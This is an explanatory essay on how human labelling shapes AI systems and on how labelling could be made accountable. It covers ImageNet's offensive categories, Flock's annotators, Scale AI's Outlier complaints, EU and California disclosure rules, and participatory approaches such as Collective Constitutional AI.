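ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that a team at Princeton and Stanford introduced in 2009, and it became the standard training material for computer vision. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. They searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check whether each picture matched the noun. The workers had no way to reject the category itself.

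This works well for "scuba diver". But WordNet's nouns for people include slurs and insults, and many of them became ImageNet categories. In *Excavating AI* (2019), the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen describe how ImageNet classed a child in sunglasses as a "failure" and a "loser", and a young man with a beer as an alcoholic. Another category was "kleptomaniac". A photograph can't show whether someone compulsively steals, so annotators could judge only by appearance. Crawford and Paglen compare this to physiognomy, the old belief that a face reveals character. They also built ImageNet Roulette, a website that ran visitors' photographs through a model trained on the person categories and labelled some visitors with racial slurs.

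ImageNet's maintainers had been reviewing the same categories. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, report what they found.

| Result of the review | Categories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 56% |
| Safe, but hard to recognise in a picture | 1,081 | 38% |
| Safe and easy to recognise | 158 | 6% |
| Total | 2,832 | 100% |

"Unsafe" covered words that are offensive in any context, such as slurs, and words that can offend when misapplied, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. The maintainers set out to remove these categories, which contained about 600,000 images.

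The review confirms Crawford and Paglen's main criticism and extends it. More than a thousand categories were harmless as words but still made poor labels, because nobody can see from a photograph that a woman is a creditor, for example. The review gives less evidence of harm to the public. Most researchers trained their models on a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Most models trained on ImageNet therefore never learned the insults. ImageNet Roulette showed the harm that the full set of labels could cause when someone used it.

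### Labels for ethnicity and emotion

Researchers still commission labels for ethnicity, often to make systems fairer. Kärkkäinen and Joo built *FairFace* (2021), a set of 108,501 photographs, because existing collections consisted mostly of white faces. Three Mechanical Turk workers assigned each face to one of seven racial groups, and a label counted if at least two agreed. If all three differed, the researchers asked three more, and discarded the photograph if those workers disagreed too.

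The resulting label records how strangers see a face, which may not be how the person would describe themselves. The aggregation rule probably also removes some of the faces that are hardest to categorize, such as those of people with mixed ancestry. A model trained on the remaining faces would still have to classify such people when it is used.

Emotion is harder to label because it changes from minute to minute and annotators can't check what the person felt. For *AffectNet* (2017), Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor had 12 annotators label about 440,000 photographs of faces with emotions such as happiness, fear and contempt. Two annotators independently labelled each of 36,000 photographs and agreed on 60.7 per cent of them. Even perfect agreement would show only how a face looks to other people. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the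 psychological evidence and concluded that a scowl isn't a reliable sign of anger, because angry people often don't scowl and people scowl for other reasons. A system that reports "angry" is predicting the word an annotator would choose, but an employer or a police officer may take it as a fact about the person.

### Flock's annotators

Flock, an American company, sells cameras that record the number plate, colour, make and model of passing vehicles, and police can search the records across the country. Axios' *Flock camera backlash adds fuel to midterm anti-AI frenzy* (2026) puts its network at 120,000 cameras. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* described training material and an online panel that Flock had accidentally exposed. These showed that Flock recruited annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and gave them guides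 on categorising footage of vehicles and people.

According to an extract in Slashdot's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers To Build Its Surveillance AI*, annotators sorted vehicles by make, colour and type, transcribed number plates and did unspecified "audio tasks". Flock had recently begun advertising a feature to detect screaming. Some annotators completed thousands of labels in two days. The reporters looked up names listed on the panel and found that some were of people in the Philippines.

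Most of these labels describe vehicles, but a car is a good proxy for its driver. Once a model can recognise a particular car, police can use the cameras to reconstruct its driver's movements, which are among the personal aspects listed in the GDPR's definition of profiling. Flock's American cameras generally fall outside that law, but police use of them can still fit the definition.

Police also use Flock to look for people directly. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches in a tool called FreeForm, which accepts ordinary descriptions such as "person on skateboard". Some searches mentioned the target's race or signs of political affiliation. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that WIRED journalists reconstructed part of the software and found an "AI-powered watch list", which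 police can use to have video cameras watch part of a city until someone fitting a description appears.

Even taken together, these reports don't show that underpaid freelancers teach cameras to pick out people by race.

| Claim about Flock | Status |
|---|---|
| Freelancers, some in the Philippines, label its data | Documented in the exposed panel and online profiles |
| Its guides include footage from American streets | Documented in screenshots with plates from at least five states |
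| Annotators see footage from particular police customers | Unclear, because the reporters couldn't establish which footage they review |
| Police have typed race into people searches | Documented in search data |
| The software can match people by race | Disputed by Flock |
| Annotators label people by race | Inferred, mainly from a Flock patent that mentions detecting "race" |

Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Collecting More Than Just Your Plate And Car Information* reports that Flock denies anyone can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality, but argues that a user can still describe a person as black, brown or white. A search log can't settle the dispute, because it records what an officer typed, not whether the software used every word. If the software does match people by race, it may have learned to do so without Flock's annotators, because models that link pictures with words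 often learn from captioned images on the web, and many of those captions mention race.

Police can also apply their own categories to people, even if no annotator has labelled the data with them. EFF, an American digital rights group, analysed the reasons officers entered when searching for number plates. It found hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 that used terms for Roma people, many with no mention of a suspected crime. The searches ran through thousands of police departments' systems, and none of those agencies appears to have objected.

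Slides from FCPS, a Flock customer, state that Flock is allowed to use the customer's data to train machine learning only after making it non-identifiable. That is hard to reconcile with annotators transcribing number plates, unless their footage comes from somewhere else or Flock considers a plate anonymous once it has removed the time and place. The City of Berkeley Commission on Labor, in California, urged the city to pause its use of Flock because of the overseas work in its letter *Public Safety Technology (Flock Safety contract)* (2026). The letter cites a news article about Flock's low-paid workers in the Philippines, along with press reports and a journal article on such work in general, so it isn't first-hand evidence about Flock.

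Flock told Axios that its cameras had helped with roughly a million police investigations and helped find around 10,000 missing people, and that it was improving its privacy features. A Senate investigation may show who sees the footage. In a letter dated 26 August 2026, Senator Hawley gave Flock until 8 September to produce documents showing who has access to the data and how (Senator Hawley's office, *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, 2026).

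### An invented guideline for a religious phrase

Words can serve as proxies too. In this fictional example, adapted from a scene imagined in asmaderja's *The Weakest Link in AI*, a labelling firm in Nairobi tells its annotators to mark every message containing "Allahu Akbar" as high risk. The phrase means "God is great", and Muslims say it in daily prayer, in joy and in grief. The guideline's author was thinking of attackers who have shouted it. The annotators follow the rule, and a messaging service trains a filter on their labels.

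Suppose the service has 10 million users, 2 million of them Muslim. In a year, 70 per cent of the Muslim users write the phrase, and so do 1 per cent of the others, perhaps because they are discussing the news. Suppose also that 100 of the 10 million are planning an attack and, to be generous to the guideline, that 90 of those 100 write the phrase. A filter that has learned the rule perfectly would flag 1.4 million Muslim users and 80,000 others. The chance that a flagged user is planning an attack follows from Bayes' theorem:

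P(attacker | flagged) = P(flagged | attacker) × P(attacker) / P(flagged)

= 0.9 × 0.00001 / 0.148

= 0.00006

The filter would flag about 16,400 innocent users for every attacker. Muslims would be 70 times as likely as other users to come under suspicion, although no annotator had labelled anyone's religion.

A better guideline, telling annotators to mark the phrase only when it accompanied a threat, might reduce the filter's false alarms to one innocent user in a thousand. If the filter still caught the same 90 attackers, it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, or 111 for each attacker. Attackers are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct ones. A service might accept that ratio if a trained person read the flagged messages before anyone acted, but not if the filter closed accounts or reported users to the police.

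The developer could easily miss the problem. Developers usually test a filter on labelled messages that they kept out of its training data. If annotators labelled those messages under the same guideline, the filter would score close to 100 per cent, because the test would count every flagged prayer as a success. To find the mistake, the developer would need to get labels from people who hadn't followed the guideline, or check what happened to the users the filter flagged.

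In 2024 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for a similar rule, under which the company removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people on its list of dangerous individuals. The Board pointed out that the word has several meanings, and that it may account for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. The rule was a moderation policy rather than a guideline for training data, but Meta made the same error of treating one word as a sufficient sign of danger.

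Labels probably don't explain some of the other evidence for this kind of bias. The essay cites a 2021 finding that models associated Muslims with violence in 66 per cent of test prompts. The figure matches an experiment by Abid, Farooqi and Zou, *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, in which GPT-3 had to continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a". OpenAI hadn't yet fine-tuned that model on annotators' answers or preferences, so the association most likely came from its pretraining text.

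### The complaints over Scale AI's Outlier platform

Labelling firms collect data about the annotators who sort other people's faces and phrases. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, announces five GDPR complaints that it filed against Scale AI on 27 October 2026. They concern Outlier, which by noyb's count has more than 900,000 freelancers. Each complaint represents one worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators.

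The GDPR puts a single lead regulator in charge of most cross-border cases, but not of the complaints against Scale AI. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so each worker complained to the authority where they live and work. Four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same practices.

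The complaints make three allegations:

- **Tracking.** Outlier's pages sent details about workers to outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, while they worked.
- **Identity checks.** Workers repeatedly had to submit identity documents and video of their faces to a verification firm called Persona.
- **Unanswered requests.** Four workers asked Scale for the data it held on them and received no reply.

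EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a Dutch worker's recording of network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to seven tracking services. The French complaint alleges that one of them, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, reports up to 19 trackers. It adds that researchers at DiPLab, a group that studies digital labour, found the recorded data could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session.

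Scale rejected the complaints on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and needs the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly. The concern about fraud is reasonable, because Dias found Brazilians secretly using ChatGPT to label posts, and a client who pays for human judgments would want to know if a chatbot had produced them. But preventing fraud doesn't obviously require sending information to advertising companies.

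In Outlier's privacy policy of March 2026, Scale states that it may collect facial measurements and activity records, and that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Since Scale acknowledges some sharing, the regulators must decide how much took place on work pages and whether it was lawful.

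A separate notice from August 2026 covers a tool that takes an image of the annotator's screen about once a minute on some projects. Contributors turn it on themselves and may stay on Outlier if they refuse, but they can't do paid work on a project that requires it. Scale stressed consent in its public statement, but in the notice it cites its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for screen monitoring. This basis requires a company to weigh its needs against workers' rights. Consent would be hard to defend as the basis, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely and those who refuse lose paid work.

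Profiling requires an evaluation, so collecting such data isn't enough on its own. The best evidence of an evaluation is in the same notice, which states that automated detections can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold pay, and that in severe cases a single image may be enough. Software that judges whether someone is cheating assesses behaviour and reliability, both of which appear in Article 4(4). Bot Mutiny reports that noyb also wants regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. If the platform scores workers to decide who gets which project, that would be profiling too, but nobody has yet documented how it decides.

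Frequent monitoring makes even rare errors matter. Suppose the software wrongly detects a severe violation in one image out of 100,000. An annotator on monitored projects for 40 hours a week produces 2,400 images a week, or 115,200 in a working year of 48 weeks. The chance of at least one false detection in that year is

1 − 0.99999^115,200 ≈ 68%

The true error rate may be far lower, and Scale may have staff check a detection before acting on it. Regulators could ask about both. No regulator had found any wrongdoing when Popular AI reviewed the case on 3 November, and noyb's announcement gives no date for a decision.

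### The EU's exemption for labelling biometric data

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that use a person's biometric data, such as an image of their face, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover the invented message filter, since a written phrase isn't biometric data. It also doesn't cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

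The labelling exemption matters most when software applies the labels. The article bans AI systems, so it doesn't cover a person who looks at a photograph and types "Asian". But in pre-labelling, a model proposes the label first. Without the exemption, a model that proposed ethnicities for a set of training photographs might be illegal, even if its only purpose was to help test another system for bias.

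The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give that purpose as the main reason for the exemption, because developers may need such labels to make sure that their data represents every group. Suppose a developer tests a face-matching system on 9,000 people from one ethnic group and 1,000 from another, and finds 45 errors in the larger group and 55 in the smaller. The error rate is 0.5 per cent for the larger group and 5.5 per cent for the smaller, which is eleven times as high. Without ethnicity labels, the developer would see only the overall rate of 1 per cent.

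Critics can object that the same labels could train the systems the article bans. "Lawfully acquired" restricts how a developer obtains the photographs but not how it later uses the labels. A company could label a million faces by ethnicity in the EU for a fairness test, then license the dataset to a firm elsewhere that builds a camera to pick out members of an ethnic minority. The ban would apply if someone sold or used that camera in the EU, but not if a foreign police force used it in its own country.

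The GDPR closes part of this gap. It forbids companies from processing data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, beliefs or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, and it requires them to state a purpose when they collect personal data. A company that reused labels from a fairness test to build a surveillance product would probably break those rules. But regulators would have to find out before they could act, and the people in the photographs are unlikely to know that anyone has labelled them.

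The fairness argument also justifies only part of the exemption. Developers have a good reason to label faces by ethnicity or skin colour, because face-matching systems have made more errors on some groups than on others. They have much less apparent reason to label faces by trade union membership or political opinion. Annotators can't see either in a photograph, just as ImageNet's workers couldn't see kleptomania, so they would have to guess, and a model trained on their guesses would learn a stereotype. Article 5(1)(g) exempts these labels on the same terms as labels for ethnicity.

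## Rules and proposals for making labelling accountable

A regulator who suspected a company of reusing ethnicity labels for surveillance would first have to find out how the company had labelled its photographs. Users who suspect that a chatbot's answers are slanted have a similar problem. Existing rules and proposals try to help by making one or more of four demands:

1. Disclose the guideline, so that outsiders can read which labels counted as correct.
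2. Disclose who labelled the data, including their employer, location, pay and training.
3. Let outsiders test what the labels did to the system.
4. Give affected people a say in what the labels should be.

Suppose a chatbot keeps answering the paracetamol question with a disclaimer instead of a dose. The guideline would show whether the developer had asked for disclaimers. If it hadn't, information about the annotators might show that they all came from a firm that trains people to reject medical answers. Comparing the model before and after training on the labels would show whether the labels caused the disclaimers. But this information wouldn't get parents a dose unless somebody could have the rule changed.

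The main laws on disclosure in the EU and California go only a short way towards the first two demands.

| Rule | What a developer must describe | Who can read it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Labelling procedures | Authorities | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, documentation of general-purpose models | The data and how the developer selected it | Authorities, on request | Enforceable since August 2026 |
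| EU AI Act, public summary for general-purpose models | Human-labelled data, in general terms | Everyone | Enforceable since August 2026, with a later deadline for older models |
| California's AB 2013 | Types of labels | Everyone | In force since January 2026 |

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act mentions labelling most directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or recognises emotions. These rules usually don't cover ordinary chatbots. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to manage annotation and labelling properly, look for biases in their data, and state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under that last requirement, anyone using ImageNet's "kleptomaniac" category would have had to state the assumption that a photograph measures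 compulsive stealing.

Article 10 also requires data to be as free of errors as possible. But the labelling guideline usually defines what counts as an error, so labels that consistently follow a bad guideline could still meet this requirement.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to cover "labelling procedures" and "the main classification choices". It doesn't specify whether the documentation must include the whole labelling guideline or just a paragraph about quality checks. The documentation is for authorities, not the public, so a rejected job applicant couldn't read how annotators had labelled good candidates. A public body that protects fundamental rights could ask to see it.

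None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling an emotion-recognition system to shops in November 2027 might therefore never have to document who decided that a scowl should be labelled as anger.

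### The EU's rules for the models behind chatbots

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the language models behind chatbots. *Annex XI* lists what their developers must document for the authorities. It covers how the developer obtained and selected the data but does not mention labelling or annotation. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, it also requires a detailed description of any "alignment and fine-tuning". A developer could include its guideline there, but nothing in the annex clearly requires it to.

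The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply, is more specific. One field covers the "methods and resources used to annotate data", along with how the developer obtained its data and generated synthetic data. The recommended length for the whole field is 300 words. By comparison, Surge AI's leaked safety guideline alone ran to 83 pages. Officials can see the form only if they request it for a stated purpose, and they must keep it confidential.

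The form also includes a sample description of how a developer trained a model. The sample covers preference labels in one sentence, which states that the developer used human preferences "to align the model with human values" and make it more useful. A developer who copied this wouldn't have to explain whose values the annotators applied.

The public can read only a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment. Data that people labelled for the developer goes in a section called "Other sources of data", together with material such as digitised documents. The developer ticks a box and describes all of this data in its own words.

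The template is a little more specific about model judges. If a developer trained its model on feedback from another general-purpose model that is already on the market, it must name that model. The public can then learn which model judged the answers, but not which principles it applied. The Commission set this limit deliberately, writing that it wanted to keep confidential how developers curate data and train their models. It designed the summary largely to help people enforce rights such as copyright, for which an author needs to know whether a developer used a book. To investigate a slant, someone would need to know which of two answers was preferred.

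The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed in September and also covers later releases of that model. OpenAI must update a summary when new training data makes a material difference. But if a developer reversed one rule in its labelling guideline and bought the same number of comparisons, a phrase such as "answers ranked by human reviewers" in its summary would still be accurate.

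The Digital Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's powers over chatbots whose maker developed the underlying model. Its officials can enter the company's offices, examine records and data, question staff and appoint outside auditors, so they could presumably read a labelling guideline. However, these powers exist to enforce the Act, which doesn't require a chatbot's guideline to be even-handed, so a slant would seldom be a breach in itself.

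### California's AB 2013

California came closer to requiring disclosure of guidelines, but the bill was later weakened. An early version of AB 2013, its law on training data, would have made developers describe each dataset, including "a clear definition of each category" in the data, with sample values, according to a California Assembly analysis. The version that the California Senate later analysed required only a "high-level summary" of the datasets, though still with a clear definition. The final text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, replaces the definition with "the types of labels used".

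The early version might have required a developer with a self-harm classifier to publish its definition of self-harm and an example of a message that met it. These would have been a small part of the guideline, but probably the part most relevant to the paracetamol question. Under the final version, the developer could probably comply by writing only "safety categories and preference rankings".

AB 2013 applies to any generative AI system released since January 2022 and available to Californians, with a few exceptions such as systems made only for national security. LawAI, a legal research institute, reads it as covering data for fine-tuning as well as pretraining. On that reading, the law covers the stages where annotators do most of their work.

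The disclosures so far are very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from "human trainers and researchers" among its sources. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller developer, mentions datasets that the company commissioned. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified any dataset by name. Goodwin points out that the law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be, so other developers will probably copy these early examples.

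Developers also risk little by disclosing too little. Another law firm, Davis+Gilbert, notes that AB 2013 sets out no specific penalty or means of enforcement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published their documentation by the deadline, but xAI sued the state shortly before the law took effect. It argues, among other things, that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the US Constitution. That argument would have been stronger against the early version, because a competitor can learn something useful from sample labels but very little from reading that a chatbot's developer used preference rankings.

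China regulates labelling in far more detail than the EU or California, but its rules are meant to control what annotators write rather than to let the public check their work.

### Published rulebooks

Some developers have published more about their rules than these laws require. When OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended the document to guide researchers and annotators who produce preference data. Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026 and said that Claude uses the text to write training conversations and rank possible answers. In an older privacy notice, Anthropic described an earlier constitution as a set of principles "to make judgments about outputs". The published text may therefore be a large part of the guideline when a model does the judging.

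That is less likely when people do the judging. In a notice about model training, Anthropic writes that human reviewers evaluate answers on criteria such as "quality, helpfulness, safety, and accuracy". Two reviewers could apply these criteria to the paracetamol question and choose opposite answers. The constitution allows more specific guidelines, which Anthropic aims to keep consistent with it. If they conflict, the constitution prevails. But most of the guidelines are private, so the public can't compare them with the constitution.

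OpenAI's latest revision of its Model Spec probably widens this gap. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it reorganised the document around five values, including "care", and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, because more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. This may well produce better answers, but outsiders can predict less from a value than from a rule. Somebody still has to decide whether a caring answer about paracetamol starts with the dose or with a question, and the public may never see that decision.

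The leaks described earlier suggest two ways a published rulebook could differ from the instructions annotators receive. First, a developer could publish only some of its instructions. xAI told its tutors not to let Grok impose opinions, but also told them to look for "woke ideology". Publishing only the rule about opinions would have been accurate but misleading. Second, a labelling firm could introduce a difference the developer didn't intend, as Surge AI may have done with its list of websites.

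### How an outsider could check a rulebook

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot questions that the rulebook settles and count how often its answers comply. This doesn't show whether the rulebook shaped the answers. A chatbot might break a published rule because annotators had received a different one, because training failed to overcome a slant from pretraining, or because a hidden system prompt interfered. Camargo proved that the answers alone can't identify the source of a slant. Compliance is ambiguous too, since annotators may have favoured the same answers for their own reasons.

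Publishing a rulebook still helps. When an odd answer breaks a published rule, the developer has to admit the mistake or change the rule, and critics can see the change. Without a rulebook, the developer could describe any odd answer as intended.

An auditor with access to the labelled data could do much better by having people label some of it again. Suppose the auditor takes 500 preference comparisons about medicine and gives them to new annotators who have read only the published rulebook. If annotators who share the developer's full guideline agree with one another 73 per cent of the time, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, the new annotators should match the original labels about that often, provided that the rulebook contains everything that matters. The standard error is

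√(0.73 × 0.27 / 500) ≈ 0.02

or two percentage points. If the new annotators matched only 60 per cent of the original labels, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the auditor should look for an unpublished rule about medical answers. A drop to 70 per cent would prove little. The auditor would also need to rule out differences in skill, ideally by giving a second new group the full guideline.

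The developer wouldn't have to publish the guideline for this test, which answers most of the objections about trade secrets. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of each guideline when annotators start using it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character produces a different code. If a court or regulator later obtained the guideline, it could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had changed the text since. It would still have to ask annotators whether they had worked from that document.

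### Documenting who made the labels

Researchers proposed standard forms for documenting data before legislators did. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. They ask dataset makers why they created the dataset, whether the data was labelled, who collected it and how much those people were paid. A careful datasheet therefore meets the second demand and part of the first. The EU adopted the word in Annex IV, which calls for developers of high-risk systems to provide "datasheets" on their training data.

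However, a datasheet describes the finished dataset from its maker's point of view and can leave out how people arrived at the labels. For the faces that annotators in Sofia labelled, an accurate datasheet could list the seven ethnicities and report high agreement without mentioning that the client had chosen the categories or that nobody had asked the annotators whether any were missing.

Miceli and colleagues wanted documentation to record such relations of power. For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), they returned to companies in Bulgaria and Argentina for a two-and-a-half-year project that included 33 interviews and five design workshops. They worked with annotators to develop prototype documents that would describe how people produce data as well as what a dataset contains. In the Sofia case, such a document could record who set the categories, what annotators asked about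 them and how the client replied.

The project shows that annotators can help design such documents, but it didn't measure whether the documents improve labels or the systems trained on them. Writing down doubts takes time, so labelling firms that document their work thoroughly may lose contracts to cheaper ones unless requesters pay for the time or a law requires every firm to do it. A record of objections could also reveal which annotators objected, so a firm would need to remove names before a client saw it.

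### Asking the public to write the rules

Documentation shows who had a say in labelling, but it doesn't let more people take part. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, tested whether members of the public could write the principles for a model judge. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited a broadly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults. Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.

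The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and rephrased the most widely supported statements as instructions for judging answers, such as choosing the less racist or sexist one. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

The team then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories on a test of stereotypes. The two models scored about equally on language and mathematics tests, people found them equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The reduction in bias was modest, and a company could have obtained it by writing the same principles itself, but the experiment is evidence that a thousand members of the public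 can produce rules that work, with no obvious loss of quality.

A majority could use such a process to impose its views. Polis offers some protection by sorting participants into groups that vote alike, of which it found two. The researchers ranked each statement by its support across groups, multiplying the following quantity for every group:

(members who agree + 1) / (members who vote + 2)

For example, everyone in a group of 700 and a group of 300 might vote on two statements. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one support the first statement, it has 72.5 per cent support overall but scores only 0.19. If 70 per cent of each group supports the second, it has slightly less support overall but scores 0.49, so it ranks higher.

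But the formula favours statements that nobody strongly dislikes, so the constitution gives the least guidance on the questions that divide people most, and the developer or the model judge still has to decide those. The formula can also exclude a rule that a minority badly needs if the majority opposes it.

The formula would be easy to game in an open vote. If 50 activists voted identically and the software treated them as a separate group, their unanimous opposition would multiply a statement's score by 1/52, which amounts to a veto. Recruiting a representative sample prevents this, but it excludes everyone the organisers don't invite, which in this case includes everyone outside the United States.

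Cost is a weaker objection here than for documentation. Paying 1,000 people $15 each for an hour costs $15,000, which Mercor pays its contractors roughly every five minutes. Turning the results into training data takes additional staff time, and a developer would have to repeat the exercise as its products and the public's views changed.

Other researchers have collected labels from a much wider public. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, surveyed their backgrounds and values, and had them rate answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100 across 8,011 conversations. PRISM links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so it meets the second demand better than any law does. The ranking of the models changed depending on which region's participants the researchers counted. Participants gained no power over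 any product, though, because developers can ignore the dataset or use only the ratings they like.

Participants also have no real say if all the options are the same in the respect they care about. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. Ordinary methods of generating candidate answers produced sets too similar for annotators to express those differences, so the researchers generated deliberately varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons of them. The two Beijing answers in China's draft standard have the same problem because neither mentions the crowds.

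For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank possible answers to contested questions, then compared their choices with its own rulebook, the Model Spec. The choices mostly agreed with the rulebook. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. Participants had more influence than those in PRISM, because the results changed a rulebook in use. But they were only consulted, since OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

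### Annotators' organisations

Annotators know more about labelling guidelines than any sample of the public, and some have organised. In 2009 the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched Turkopticon, a website where workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk review requesters for pay, speed of payment, communication and fairness in rejecting work. These reviews can affect labels as well as pay, because they give requesters a reason not to reject honest answers that differ from the majority's.

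In 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. Michael Geoffrey Asia, the Kenyan who worked as the person behind AI sex bots, is now an officer of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and conditions. An organisation can make it safer for annotators to object to a guideline, because it can complain without identifying the person who noticed the problem.

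Annotators' organisations mostly negotiate with labelling firms, which often don't write the labelling guidelines. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that managers or clients often choose which values a project prioritises. A union could win better pay from a firm in Nairobi without gaining influence over a guideline written in California. To influence the guideline, it would need the requester to join the negotiations, but annotators who know their project only by a code name can't identify the requester.

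Annotators' interests also differ from the public's. A union has good reason to bargain over pay and exposure to distressing material, but less reason to bargain over whether a chatbot mentions Beijing's smog. Its members may have strong views on a rule that marks "Allahu Akbar" as high risk, particularly if their relatives use the filtered service, but nobody elected them to represent the service's users.

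Their organisations are better placed to help with the first demand. A regulator who obtained a written guideline wouldn't know what trainers had added in meetings and calls, or which rules reviewers had enforced. Annotators could describe both, but their NDAs would have to let them speak to regulators, and those who came forward would need protection from losing their work.
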